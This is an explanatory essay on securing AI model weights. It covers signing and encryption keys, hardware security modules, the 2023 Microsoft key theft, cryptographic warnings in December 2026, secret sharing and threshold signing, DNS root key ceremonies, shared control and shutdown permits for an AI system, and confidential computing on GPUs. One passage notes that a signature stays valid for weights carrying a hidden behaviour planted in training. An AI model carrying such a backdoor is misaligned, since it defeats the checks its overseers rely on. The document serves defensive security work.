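| Credential-signing key | Issue login tokens | Impersonate the users those tokens cover |
| Weight-encryption key | Make stored weights readable | Read an encrypted copy of the weights |

The holder of a release-signing key can approve a new version but may be unable to install it on the servers. A thief likewise needs both the key and a way to deliver an altered file. A holder who refuses to sign can prevent updates on every server that requires a valid signature, but a model that is already running will keep running.

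Firmware signatures are checked in a chain. The manufacturer builds a public key, or a digest of one, into the chip along with a small program that runs first. That program checks the firmware's signature before starting it, the firmware checks the next piece of software, and so on up to the operating system. The built-in key and program are the device's root of trust. Someone who can sign firmware can change software that every later check relies on.

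Credential-signing keys matter because many services verify a login by checking a signature instead of a central list. After a user logs in, an identity service issues a token, a short signed message that contains the user's name, the service they may use and an expiry time. Other services check the signature and accept what the token contains. Anyone with the signing key can create a token for any user without that user's password. A forged administrator's token could give access to the stored model weights.

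The key that encrypts the weights is separate from the signing key. Companies commonly encrypt a large file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second, which stays in protected hardware. To load the weights, a server sends the hardware a request to decrypt the first key. Whoever controls the second key can refuse the request, which prevents the server from loading the model after a restart. Refusal has no immediate effect on a server that already has the decrypted weights in memory.

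### What a valid signature shows

If the signature method is still secure, a valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key signed exactly these bytes.

A signature doesn't identify the person who used the key. The developer's release manager, another employee with access and a thief would all produce signatures that pass the same check. A signature alone links a release to the company at most, so a company that wants to know which of its engineers approved the release needs its own record of who asked for the signature.

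The signature also does not show that the signer was entitled to sign. A company may require a safety review before each release, but an engineer who can use the key can skip the review and still produce a valid signature. The company could set up the signing software to require proof of approval first, but it would then have to protect that software as carefully as the key.

A signed model can still be dangerous. A signature protects only against tampering after signing, so if someone planted a hidden behaviour during training, the developer's signature will be valid for the corrupted weights. An old release with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could install it in place of the corrected version unless the server checks version numbers too.

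The insurance claims handler from the earlier example receives only text, so they couldn't tell which weights file produced it even if Anthropic published a signed digest of Claude's weights. Attestation, a chip's signed report on the software it is running, is meant to help with this. But even proof that the right weights were loaded would not have revealed some of the faults of August 2025, when wrong settings outside the weights made Claude's answers worse.

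### Storing, replacing and cancelling keys

A private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as any other file. Companies therefore keep important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can create a key internally and use it without releasing it. To sign a release, the company's software sends the module a digest of the release and gets back a signature.

An intruder who takes over that software can't copy the key out of the module, but can request signatures from it for as long as the access lasts. The module receives only a digest, so it can't check whether the model the digest was computed from has passed a review. The company can require approval from several people, or use a threshold scheme that divides the key among them. It can also compare the module's log with its list of approved releases.

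Many computers contain a TPM, a small security chip that can store a private key but protects it less well than more expensive devices do. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from one costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Most thieves wouldn't go to that expense, but it is a small sum for a government or for a criminal who expects to steal a valuable model.

Companies also replace their keys on a schedule, which is called rotation. Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, but only if the software that checks signatures stops accepting the old key.

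If a company learns that a key has been stolen, it can't wait for the next rotation. It has to revoke the key, which means telling everyone who checks signatures to stop trusting it. How quickly this works depends on how the message reaches them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, can send revocations directly to its users' browsers, and reports that it protected users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the certificate company eMudhra in November 2026. A server with no outside connection, such as one in the isolated enclaves of the draft SL5 standard, would not receive such a message until someone brought it in.

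Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on the genuine signatures made with it. A signer can write any date into a signed file, so a thief can backdate a forgery to before the theft. Unless an independent service recorded when each signature first appeared, the developer may have to sign all its current releases again with a new key.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The review linked the hackers, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

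The key signed login tokens for Microsoft's consumer accounts. It should not have worked for business and government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed tokens signed with the consumer key to work there too. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could have entered essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

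Microsoft's software correctly verified the signatures, but it accepted them without checking whether that key was authorised for those accounts.

Microsoft had also failed to rotate the key. It created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A badly handled rotation can lock out honest users immediately, whereas keeping an old key may never cause harm, which helps explain the decision to stop.

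The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023. It had paid for a more detailed log of who opened its mail, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have that log, so they would have found an intrusion much harder to notice.

Nobody has publicly established how or when the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that a crashed system had left the key in a diagnostic file, which the hackers then took from an engineer's account. It later found no diagnostic file containing the key, but didn't correct its published account until March 2024. The company had considered 46 explanations, including an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and an attacker with a quantum computer that could calculate it.

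The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. Its report shows how much an outside inquiry can add to what can be learned from a signature. But the board couldn't penalise Microsoft or compel it to give evidence, and it didn't establish how the key was stolen.

### The warnings of December 2026

An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones would not need to steal them. On 2 December 2026, US agencies gave reason to take that possibility more seriously. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. In a joint statement, the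 NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

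Many people confused these findings with four papers that Anthropic had released on 30 November, which the company says are unrelated. The papers concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, rely on hard problems about lattices. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Anthropic's explanation that one paper describes a quantum attack that is faster in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing attacks. The result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, although the company still considered the standards among the strongest options. An outside group of more than 20 cryptographers agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended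 continuing the move to them.

#### Valsorda and Hurst on the NSA's list

With the more serious findings still secret, cryptographers tried to infer from the NSA's advice which methods were vulnerable. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for EdDSA, a signature method that commonly uses a 256-bit curve. It hadn't listed RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and it accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Valsorda also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no great advance in quantum hardware.

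Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would probably have included them even without a new attack. Hurst thought a simpler explanation was likely: AI is getting better at mathematics, and the government knows how long it takes to replace the cryptography in its systems.

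In Valsorda's favour, the NSA allowed 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it but made no such exception for P-256, which is stronger by the usual estimates. Garrett saw two possible explanations. The NSA may know of equipment that can't use anything better than 2,048-bit RSA, but of none that supports P-256 without also supporting P-384. The other possibility is that P-256 is now weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

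On 3 December, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key. A certificate authority vouches for websites' keys, and one of its own keys can sign a certificate for any site. Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys. Hurst inferred from this that Google considered the problem urgent but thought the attack too expensive to use against any but the most valuable keys.

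Google's decision adds to the evidence from the NSA's wording that P-256 has a weakness. Mozilla also began to move away from P-256, but that adds little evidence, because nobody had told it what the discoveries were. Its engineers were assuming that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer quoted in the Reuters story *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), saw no sign that either company believed there was a practical break of P-256. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a break of any signature method in current use.

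#### What a weak curve would mean for signed models

The OpenSSF project's software accepts P-256 keys, among others. If P-256 became breakable, an attacker could calculate a developer's private key from its public key and sign altered weights. The developer's hardware security module would still hold the original key safely, and its log would contain nothing unusual. A valid signature would no longer show even that the file had been signed with the developer's copy of the key. A developer that had released a harmful model could also claim that someone had forged its signature.

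Anyone who knew the method would also have some of the power of every holder of an affected key. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the researchers should have published their results. The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026) quotes his complaint that people were competing for a place on "the leak chain". Publication would let everyone judge which keys to replace first, but could also help attackers before the owners of slow-moving systems had replaced any. The case for delaying publication is strongest if those owners use the time to replace their keys.

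The switch to post-quantum cryptography is further along for encryption than for signatures. Planners dealt with encryption first because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, whereas a forged login is useful only while the service still accepts the key. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that 37 of 40 well-known websites tested used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. US deadlines for the most important government systems also put encryption first, with encryption keys due by 2030 and signatures by 2031. If an ordinary computer can forge signatures, the reason for giving them a later deadline no longer holds.

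### Keys built into hardware

Chrome can set a deadline about 15 weeks away because website certificates are easy to replace. Most last 90 days and renew automatically, and every browser already accepts alternatives to P-256. Hurst notes that more than 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline.

Firmware keys can be hard to replace. A manufacturer often stores the public key, or its digest, in parts of the chip that can be written only once, and puts the program that checks signatures in read-only memory. Some chips have room for spare keys, which help if someone steals the first signing key, but not if the signature method itself fails and the chip can't use another. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warned that such protections may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

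Signature size is another obstacle. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while one made with the middle-strength version of ML-DSA is 3,309 bytes, about 50 times as large. A modern server has plenty of room for that, but the small program that starts a chip may have very little memory.

Where a manufacturer can replace the key, the device usually accepts the new one because the old key has signed it. An attacker who can forge the old key's signature could therefore send a different replacement first. Even after a new key is added, the device remains exposed until it stops trusting the old one, as Hurst points out about certificates. The manufacturer has to remove the old key without disabling devices that haven't yet received software signed with the new one.

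An attacker who forges a signature still has to get the firmware onto the device, so an operator can still protect an old device by restricting who can reach it and who can install updates. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be upgraded, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. These measures give less protection to a data centre that rents its machines to strangers, or to one trying to keep out a state that can tamper with equipment before delivery.

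It is cheapest to deal with the problem before buying the hardware. Hurst suggests asking the vendor how to change the method a device uses to check its firmware. If that would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose a different product.

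## Can a key be split so that nobody acts alone?

A hardware security module stops an employee from copying a key but not from using it. To prevent any one employee from decrypting its stored weights or signing an altered model, a company can require several people to act together. It can enforce this with an approval rule in software, with shares of a key that people later recombine, or with a method that lets each person compute part of a signature.

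### Two-person approval

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put access to its model weights under two-party control, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The paper presents two-party control as a practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations.

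Two-person approval relies on software that can grant access by itself but is set to wait for two approvals. This doesn't split a key, so everyone has to trust whoever administers the software. An administrator who can edit the rule, or create a second account and use it to approve their own request, can act alone. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, but didn't say which controls.

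The rule protects mainly against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. ASL-3 excludes the risk from "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes the employees who use two-party control. According to Anthropic, this gap was still open in August 2026.

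Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If Claude's review replaced a colleague's, one employee could get a harmful change through whenever the model missed it.

### Rebuilding a secret from shares

Cryptography can prevent the administrator from approving requests alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses the example of 11 scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each scientist one point on a curve that encodes a secret, and any six points are enough to recover it.

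The simplest version uses a straight line and needs two holders out of three. Let the secret be 5, and choose a random slope, say 3. The line is

f(x) = 5 + 3x

with arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three holders receive one point each:

- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11, which becomes 0
- f(3) = 14, which becomes 3

Suppose the first and third holders combine their points, (1, 8) and (3, 3). The slope of the line is (3 − 8)/(3 − 1) = −5/2. Modulo 11, −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6/2 = 3. Going back one step from x = 1 gives f(0) = 8 − 3 = 5.

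The first holder knows only that the line passes through (1, 8). If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If it were 10, the slope would have to be −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. An outsider with no share could guess a secret this small one time in 11, but a real scheme uses a prime number too large for guessing to work.

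To require k holders instead of two, the scheme uses a curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine. The person setting up the scheme can also give some people more than one share. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. The president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone.

The executives in that example keep their shares on magnetic cards. A signing machine reads the cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, but the executives have to trust it while it runs, because a tampered machine could keep the key. They also have to trust that whoever created the shares didn't save a copy of the key.

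The holders also depend on one another's honesty. If the first holder in the numerical example announced 9 instead of 8, the others would calculate 1 as the secret. The first holder would know the size of the error and could correct for it to recover the real secret, 5. Later schemes publish extra values that let everyone check each share.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing removes the moment at which one machine has the whole key. It works most easily with signature methods such as EdDSA, whose central formula is simpler than that of ECDSA:

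s = k + ed

As before, d is the private key and k is a secret one-time number, and e depends on the message. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, several people can each calculate part of the result.

The same shares can split a private key of 5. The first and third holders would recover it by multiplying their shares by 7 and 5 and adding the results: 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. The first holder's part of that sum is 56, or 1, and the third's is 15, or 4. To sign, each picks a random one-time number. The first picks 6 and the third picks 9. If e is 2, the first sends 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the third sends 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, which is 6. The two results add up to 14, or 3.

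Someone with the whole key would get the same answer. The combined one-time number is 6 + 9 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Neither holder has revealed a share, because the random numbers hide the shares. Real protocols add steps that stop a dishonest holder from choosing a one-time number after seeing the others'.

The holders can also create the key jointly. Each holder draws a random line and gives every holder one point on it, and each then adds up the points they received. The private key is the sum of the lines' secrets, which nobody ever calculates. If a company instead generates an ordinary key and then splits it, whoever split it could have kept a copy.

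Splitting a key still requires trust that fewer than k holders will conspire or lose control of their devices. If they all use the same signing program, its supplier could compromise them together. The holders also need an independent way to check what they are signing, because they too may see only a digest. The finished signature usually looks like any other and doesn't show which holders took part. Splitting a key also doesn't help against someone who can calculate it from the public key, which is the danger behind the warnings of December 2026.

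### Compromise and loss

Requiring more holders makes a key harder to steal and easier to lose. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 2% chance of losing their share. An attacker beats a two-of-three scheme by compromising exactly two holders or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

A three-of-three scheme is compromised only if all three shares are compromised, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But the scheme becomes unusable if anyone loses a share, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

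| Scheme | Attacker can use the key | Key becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| Five of seven | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

A three-of-three key, which can be used only if all three holders take part, is almost three times as likely to be lost as a key held by one person. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held its annual election on Helios, an electronic voting system, and split the key material needed to decrypt the result among three trustees. All three had to take part, so that no two of them could read the votes on their own. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, and nobody could decrypt the tally (IACR, 2025).

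The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. It also switched to a two-of-three rule and promised the trustees a written procedure. The new rule lets the election survive one lost key, but it also lets two trustees act without the third, which the original design was meant to prevent. The lost key delayed the election by a month, but if it had encrypted the only copy of a model's weights, the owner would have lost the model.

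In the table, five-of-seven is better than three-of-three on both counts, but only if the seven holders fail independently, which seven employees of one company don't. Their manager can give them all the same order, one administrator may manage all their laptops, and a single court order may bind them all. If there is a 1% chance that something like this compromises everyone at once, an attacker's chance of success against three-of-three rises from 0.0125% to about 1.01%, and adding more colleagues can't bring it below 1%. Holders outside the company reduce this risk, provided that the company doesn't pay them, supply their equipment or choose their replacements.

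### The internet's root key

Outside holders have for years helped to guard the root key of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures protect those translations from forgery, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit organisation ICANN, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites in the United States.

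About every three months, IANA holds a ceremony to sign the keys that the American company Verisign uses to sign the DNS root zone each day. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends its request a month or two ahead, with the quarter divided into nine overlapping periods. The content to be signed is therefore settled before the ceremony.

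IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Each module contains the whole root key and the officers' credentials only switch it on, so this isn't threshold signing. Secret sharing protects the backups. A separate master key encrypts them, and five of seven other outsiders must combine their shares to rebuild that key. Each of these outsiders must prove every year that they still have their share.

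The cards that activate the module stay in safe-deposit boxes inside IANA's facilities, and the officers carry the physical keys to those boxes, according to The Register (2020). IANA's published policy sets the PIN on every card to "11223344", so the PIN adds no secrecy. Everything needed to use the root key is therefore inside buildings that IANA controls, behind locks that a drill could open.

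In March 2020 that became a practical question, because the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* notes that the organisation had spread its representatives around the world to reduce risk. With travel restricted, their distance from one another became a risk itself. Signatures on the root expire, and ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). IANA's options included having officers send in the keys to their boxes and drilling the boxes open. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their owners would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

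Four representatives sent their keys to staff, who stood in for them at the root key-signing ceremony on 23 April 2020, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the participants signed for three quarters at once, which delayed the next meeting. IANA had changed its policy 16 days earlier to allow signing further ahead. The policy now requires IANA to withhold these early signatures until closer to the time they are used, and executives of both IANA and Verisign must approve the procedure.

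The episode shows that the officers' veto was largely procedural. IANA's staff ran a ceremony without any of them in the room, although those who sent keys had consented. Publicity may be the strongest safeguard. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script and the signing logs. Anyone who used the key secretly would have to leave no signs on the sealed bags and locked boxes that officers see at the next ceremony.

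Urgent signing went ahead in 2020, but replacing the root key had to wait. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that IANA had planned the replacement for 2021 and that the travel problem stopped its preparations. IANA later abandoned one new key because the hardware was reaching the end of its life, and scheduled first use of the next for 11 October 2026. At the August ceremony, the participants prepared for that change by signing several versions of the coming quarter's keys. The logs include one version for making the change, one for keeping the current key and others for reversing the change, so IANA wouldn't need another meeting if the change went wrong.

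### Codes on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, some of which were on or near allied aircraft. The locks meant that someone who had a weapon could not use it without the code. American rules also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon.

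Several people have to act before a nuclear weapon can be used, but the president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. Neither the lock nor the two-person rule gives the crew authority to judge whether the order is wise. A company has the same problem if its chief executive can tell both approvers to grant access to the weights.

People who fear being locked out may also weaken a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept a similar code on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

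An encrypted weights file is like a locked weapon, except that entering a weapon's code unlocks only that weapon, while anyone who obtains the decrypted weights once can make as many unlocked copies as they like.

### Dividing control of an AI system

Companies or states could share custody of an AI system by dividing the key that encrypts its weights, the key that signs new versions, or both. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate, which describes rival developers and governments well. The mathematics is easier than getting the parties to agree on who holds the shares, which acts need approval and what happens in a deadlock.

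Suppose five organisations each hold one share of a key, and any three can use it. If three are companies in the same country, its government might compel them all and so control the key. The parties should therefore count how many independent authorities could control the shares. Unequal shares can hide the same problem, as with Shamir's company president, who holds enough shares to act alone. When a holder leaves, the others can issue new shares of the same secret that don't combine with the old ones. But enough former holders with old shares could still rebuild the secret, so replacing the key is safer.

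A group could not approve every answer from a system that handles millions of requests, but it could approve less frequent acts, with a different threshold for each. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Act | Holders needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Load the weights on new machines | 3 of 5 | Doesn't control what the machines' users ask |
| Install altered weights | 4 of 5 | Two holders can block an urgent repair |
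| Stop the system | 2 of 5 | Two rivals can halt a service that others need |
| Restart it | 3 of 5 | Three holders can keep it off |

If k of n holders must agree to an act, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. The low threshold for stopping reflects a judgement that a wrongful stop usually does less damage than a wrongful change. That judgement is harder to defend if hospitals or power companies depend on the system.

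Withholding a decryption key doesn't stop servers that are already running, so the group also needs a way to shut them down. It could require every server to obtain a new signed permit, perhaps every three weeks, and to shut down without one. The root key's signatures similarly expire after at most 21 days. If the holders deadlocked, expiring permits would stop the system, whereas permanent permission would leave the old version running. Holders who prefer the default outcome can get it by refusing to agree to anything else, so the choice of default gives them bargaining power before any dispute begins.

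An emergency rule needs even more care, because whoever can declare an emergency may be able to avoid the ordinary threshold. One partial solution, suggested by the root ceremonies, is to approve likely responses in advance. Whenever the holders approve a new version of the model, they could also sign a permit to return to the previous one. An operator could then undo a faulty release within minutes, but couldn't use the emergency to install something nobody had examined. A flaw that affected every earlier version would still require a quick meeting, and some holders might be unreachable or under pressure from their governments.

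All of this assumes that no member can take the decrypted weights and leave. A company that runs the model on its own servers might copy the weights from memory and then ignore the other four holders. In principle, the members could also split the weights, so that each holds a random-looking share of every number and they compute answers together. This requires constant communication and is far slower than ordinary computing, so it is impractical for a large public service. Otherwise, the group needs machines that can use the weights without revealing them to the operator.

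An AI consortium would also need members willing to accept a veto. The root key's holders nearly always want the same thing, a fresh set of signatures whose content Verisign prepared weeks before. The consortium's members would be voting on whether to release a more capable model, restrict a customer or shut down a profitable service. A developer with a clear lead has little reason to let its competitors make those decisions.

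## Can weights be tied to approved machines?

Confidential computing, which RAND's scale adds at SL4, is meant to protect weights while a server is using them. The weights stay encrypted until a chip has shown that it is running software approved by the weights' owner. The server then decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator.

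*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes such a design. It assumes that the developer that owns the model, the customer who owns the data and the company that owns the machines distrust one another. The design relies on protected hardware because computing with weights without decrypting them is not yet practical for large models.

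### From start-up to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server without letting the company copy the weights. The server stores an encrypted copy, and the developer keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.

1. When the server starts, the root of trust hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on.
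2. A small program called a loader starts inside the trusted execution environment and creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
3. The chip signs an attestation report that contains the record of what has started and the loader's temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the chip's signature and compares the record with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader.
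6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the trusted execution environment and runs the model.

The record in the report is called a measurement. The chip keeps it in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. Each new piece of software changes the register to

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the new piece)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means writing one number after the other. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so a program that starts late can't erase the trace of one that started before it.

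The cloud company's software carries the messages between the loader and the key service. It can see the encrypted reply but can't decrypt it, because the temporary private key never leaves the trusted execution environment. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the chip's signature covers the original.

The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can publish its code. The approved list also doesn't have to change with every release, because one loader can run many models.

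The cloud company can still stop the model by switching off the server or refusing to carry the loader's messages. Confidential computing is meant to remove only the company's ability to copy the weights, read the data and alter the program.

### Who writes the approved list?

The approved list determines which programs can obtain the key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model's owner is supposed to control this list. They warn that anyone allowed to edit it can in effect decrypt the weights by approving a program that copies them out. An attacker who took over the right administrator's account could do the same without defeating the chip's security.

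Where the key service runs affects who has this power. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But the cloud company could then bypass the list, and it is one of the parties the design is supposed to exclude. A developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, but building a secure service and checking the reports correctly are both difficult.

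The key service can also run inside a trusted execution environment, so the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. However, some trusted execution environments have no permanent storage, so a key kept only in memory would be lost when the machine restarted.

The owner also has to remove old entries. If researchers find a flaw in an approved loader, an attacker can start that version, obtain an accurate report and a key, and then exploit the flaw. Removing the entry prevents this but cuts off any legitimate server that hasn't installed the new version.

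A group that shares control of a model could apply a threshold scheme to the list. If four of five members had to sign each change, no member could approve a leaky program alone. Members would need to read each program's source code and also check that the program matches it, because whoever builds the program could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, a process that gives exactly the same program every time from the same source code. Each member can then build the program independently and compare digests.

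### Nvidia's chips and systems with many of them

Large models run mainly on accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs, which are separate from a server's main processor, so the protected area has to cover both and the connection between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. Intel's technology isolates the software on the main processor, Nvidia's confidential mode does the same on the GPUs, and each produces its own attestation report. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

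Published accounts disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the memory holds them unencrypted and the chip only restricts who can read it, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantees as given, so their statement isn't evidence that the memory is encrypted. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically probe the GPU.

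Nvidia's protection covers groups of GPUs joined by its NVLink connections. The largest such group is a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, according to Jain and colleagues. Confidential mode doesn't encrypt traffic between racks, which travels over ordinary networks. On the server Asad and Grunseid used, this mode also prevents the network card from reading GPU memory directly, so data for another server has to take a slower route through the main processor. They didn't measure how much this slows a model spread over several servers. A newer hardware standard could restore direct access, but their system didn't support it.

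### How much speed does protection cost?

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One chip, adapted software | about 1% |
| One chip, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Four chips, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight chips, long answers | about 3% |
| Eight chips, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight chips | 11–24% |

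Most of the slowdown on a single chip comes from how the main processor sends commands to the GPU. It may send well over a hundred commands to produce each token, and encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with 181 commands per step, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid estimate the slowdown by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. Their formula underestimates the slowdown in this test, where the added time comes to about 20 microseconds per command.

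When several chips work together, the slowdown also depends on how much data they exchange. Encryption reduced the speed of their connections by about 10% to 18%. The chips exchange the most data while they process the question, so the average delay per token is smaller for long answers. Training involves heavy data exchange throughout. Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown in training as 10% to 13%, but one of their three training set-ups, which used a more compact number format, took 24% longer.

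Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low figure, but other teams have reported similar results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reported losses of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's older H100 chip, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by employees of the company Phala Network, reported losses of less than 7% for most typical questions. *EnclaveX* (2026) shows the same pattern on the H200, with high losses for small jobs and lower losses for large ones. A busy service with a large model therefore has little reason to reject confidential computing because of its speed, provided its engineers adapt the software.

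Loading a model takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the main processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without. This matters little if the model stays loaded for weeks, but a service that keeps switching between models is delayed each time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Martinez Ibarra and colleagues found such switching slower in confidential mode.

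Engineers also lose some of their diagnostic tools. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling because an attacker could use them to learn what is in protected memory. Anthropic's privacy rules already slowed its diagnosis of the August 2025 faults, and similar faults would be harder to find in a system that operators can't inspect.

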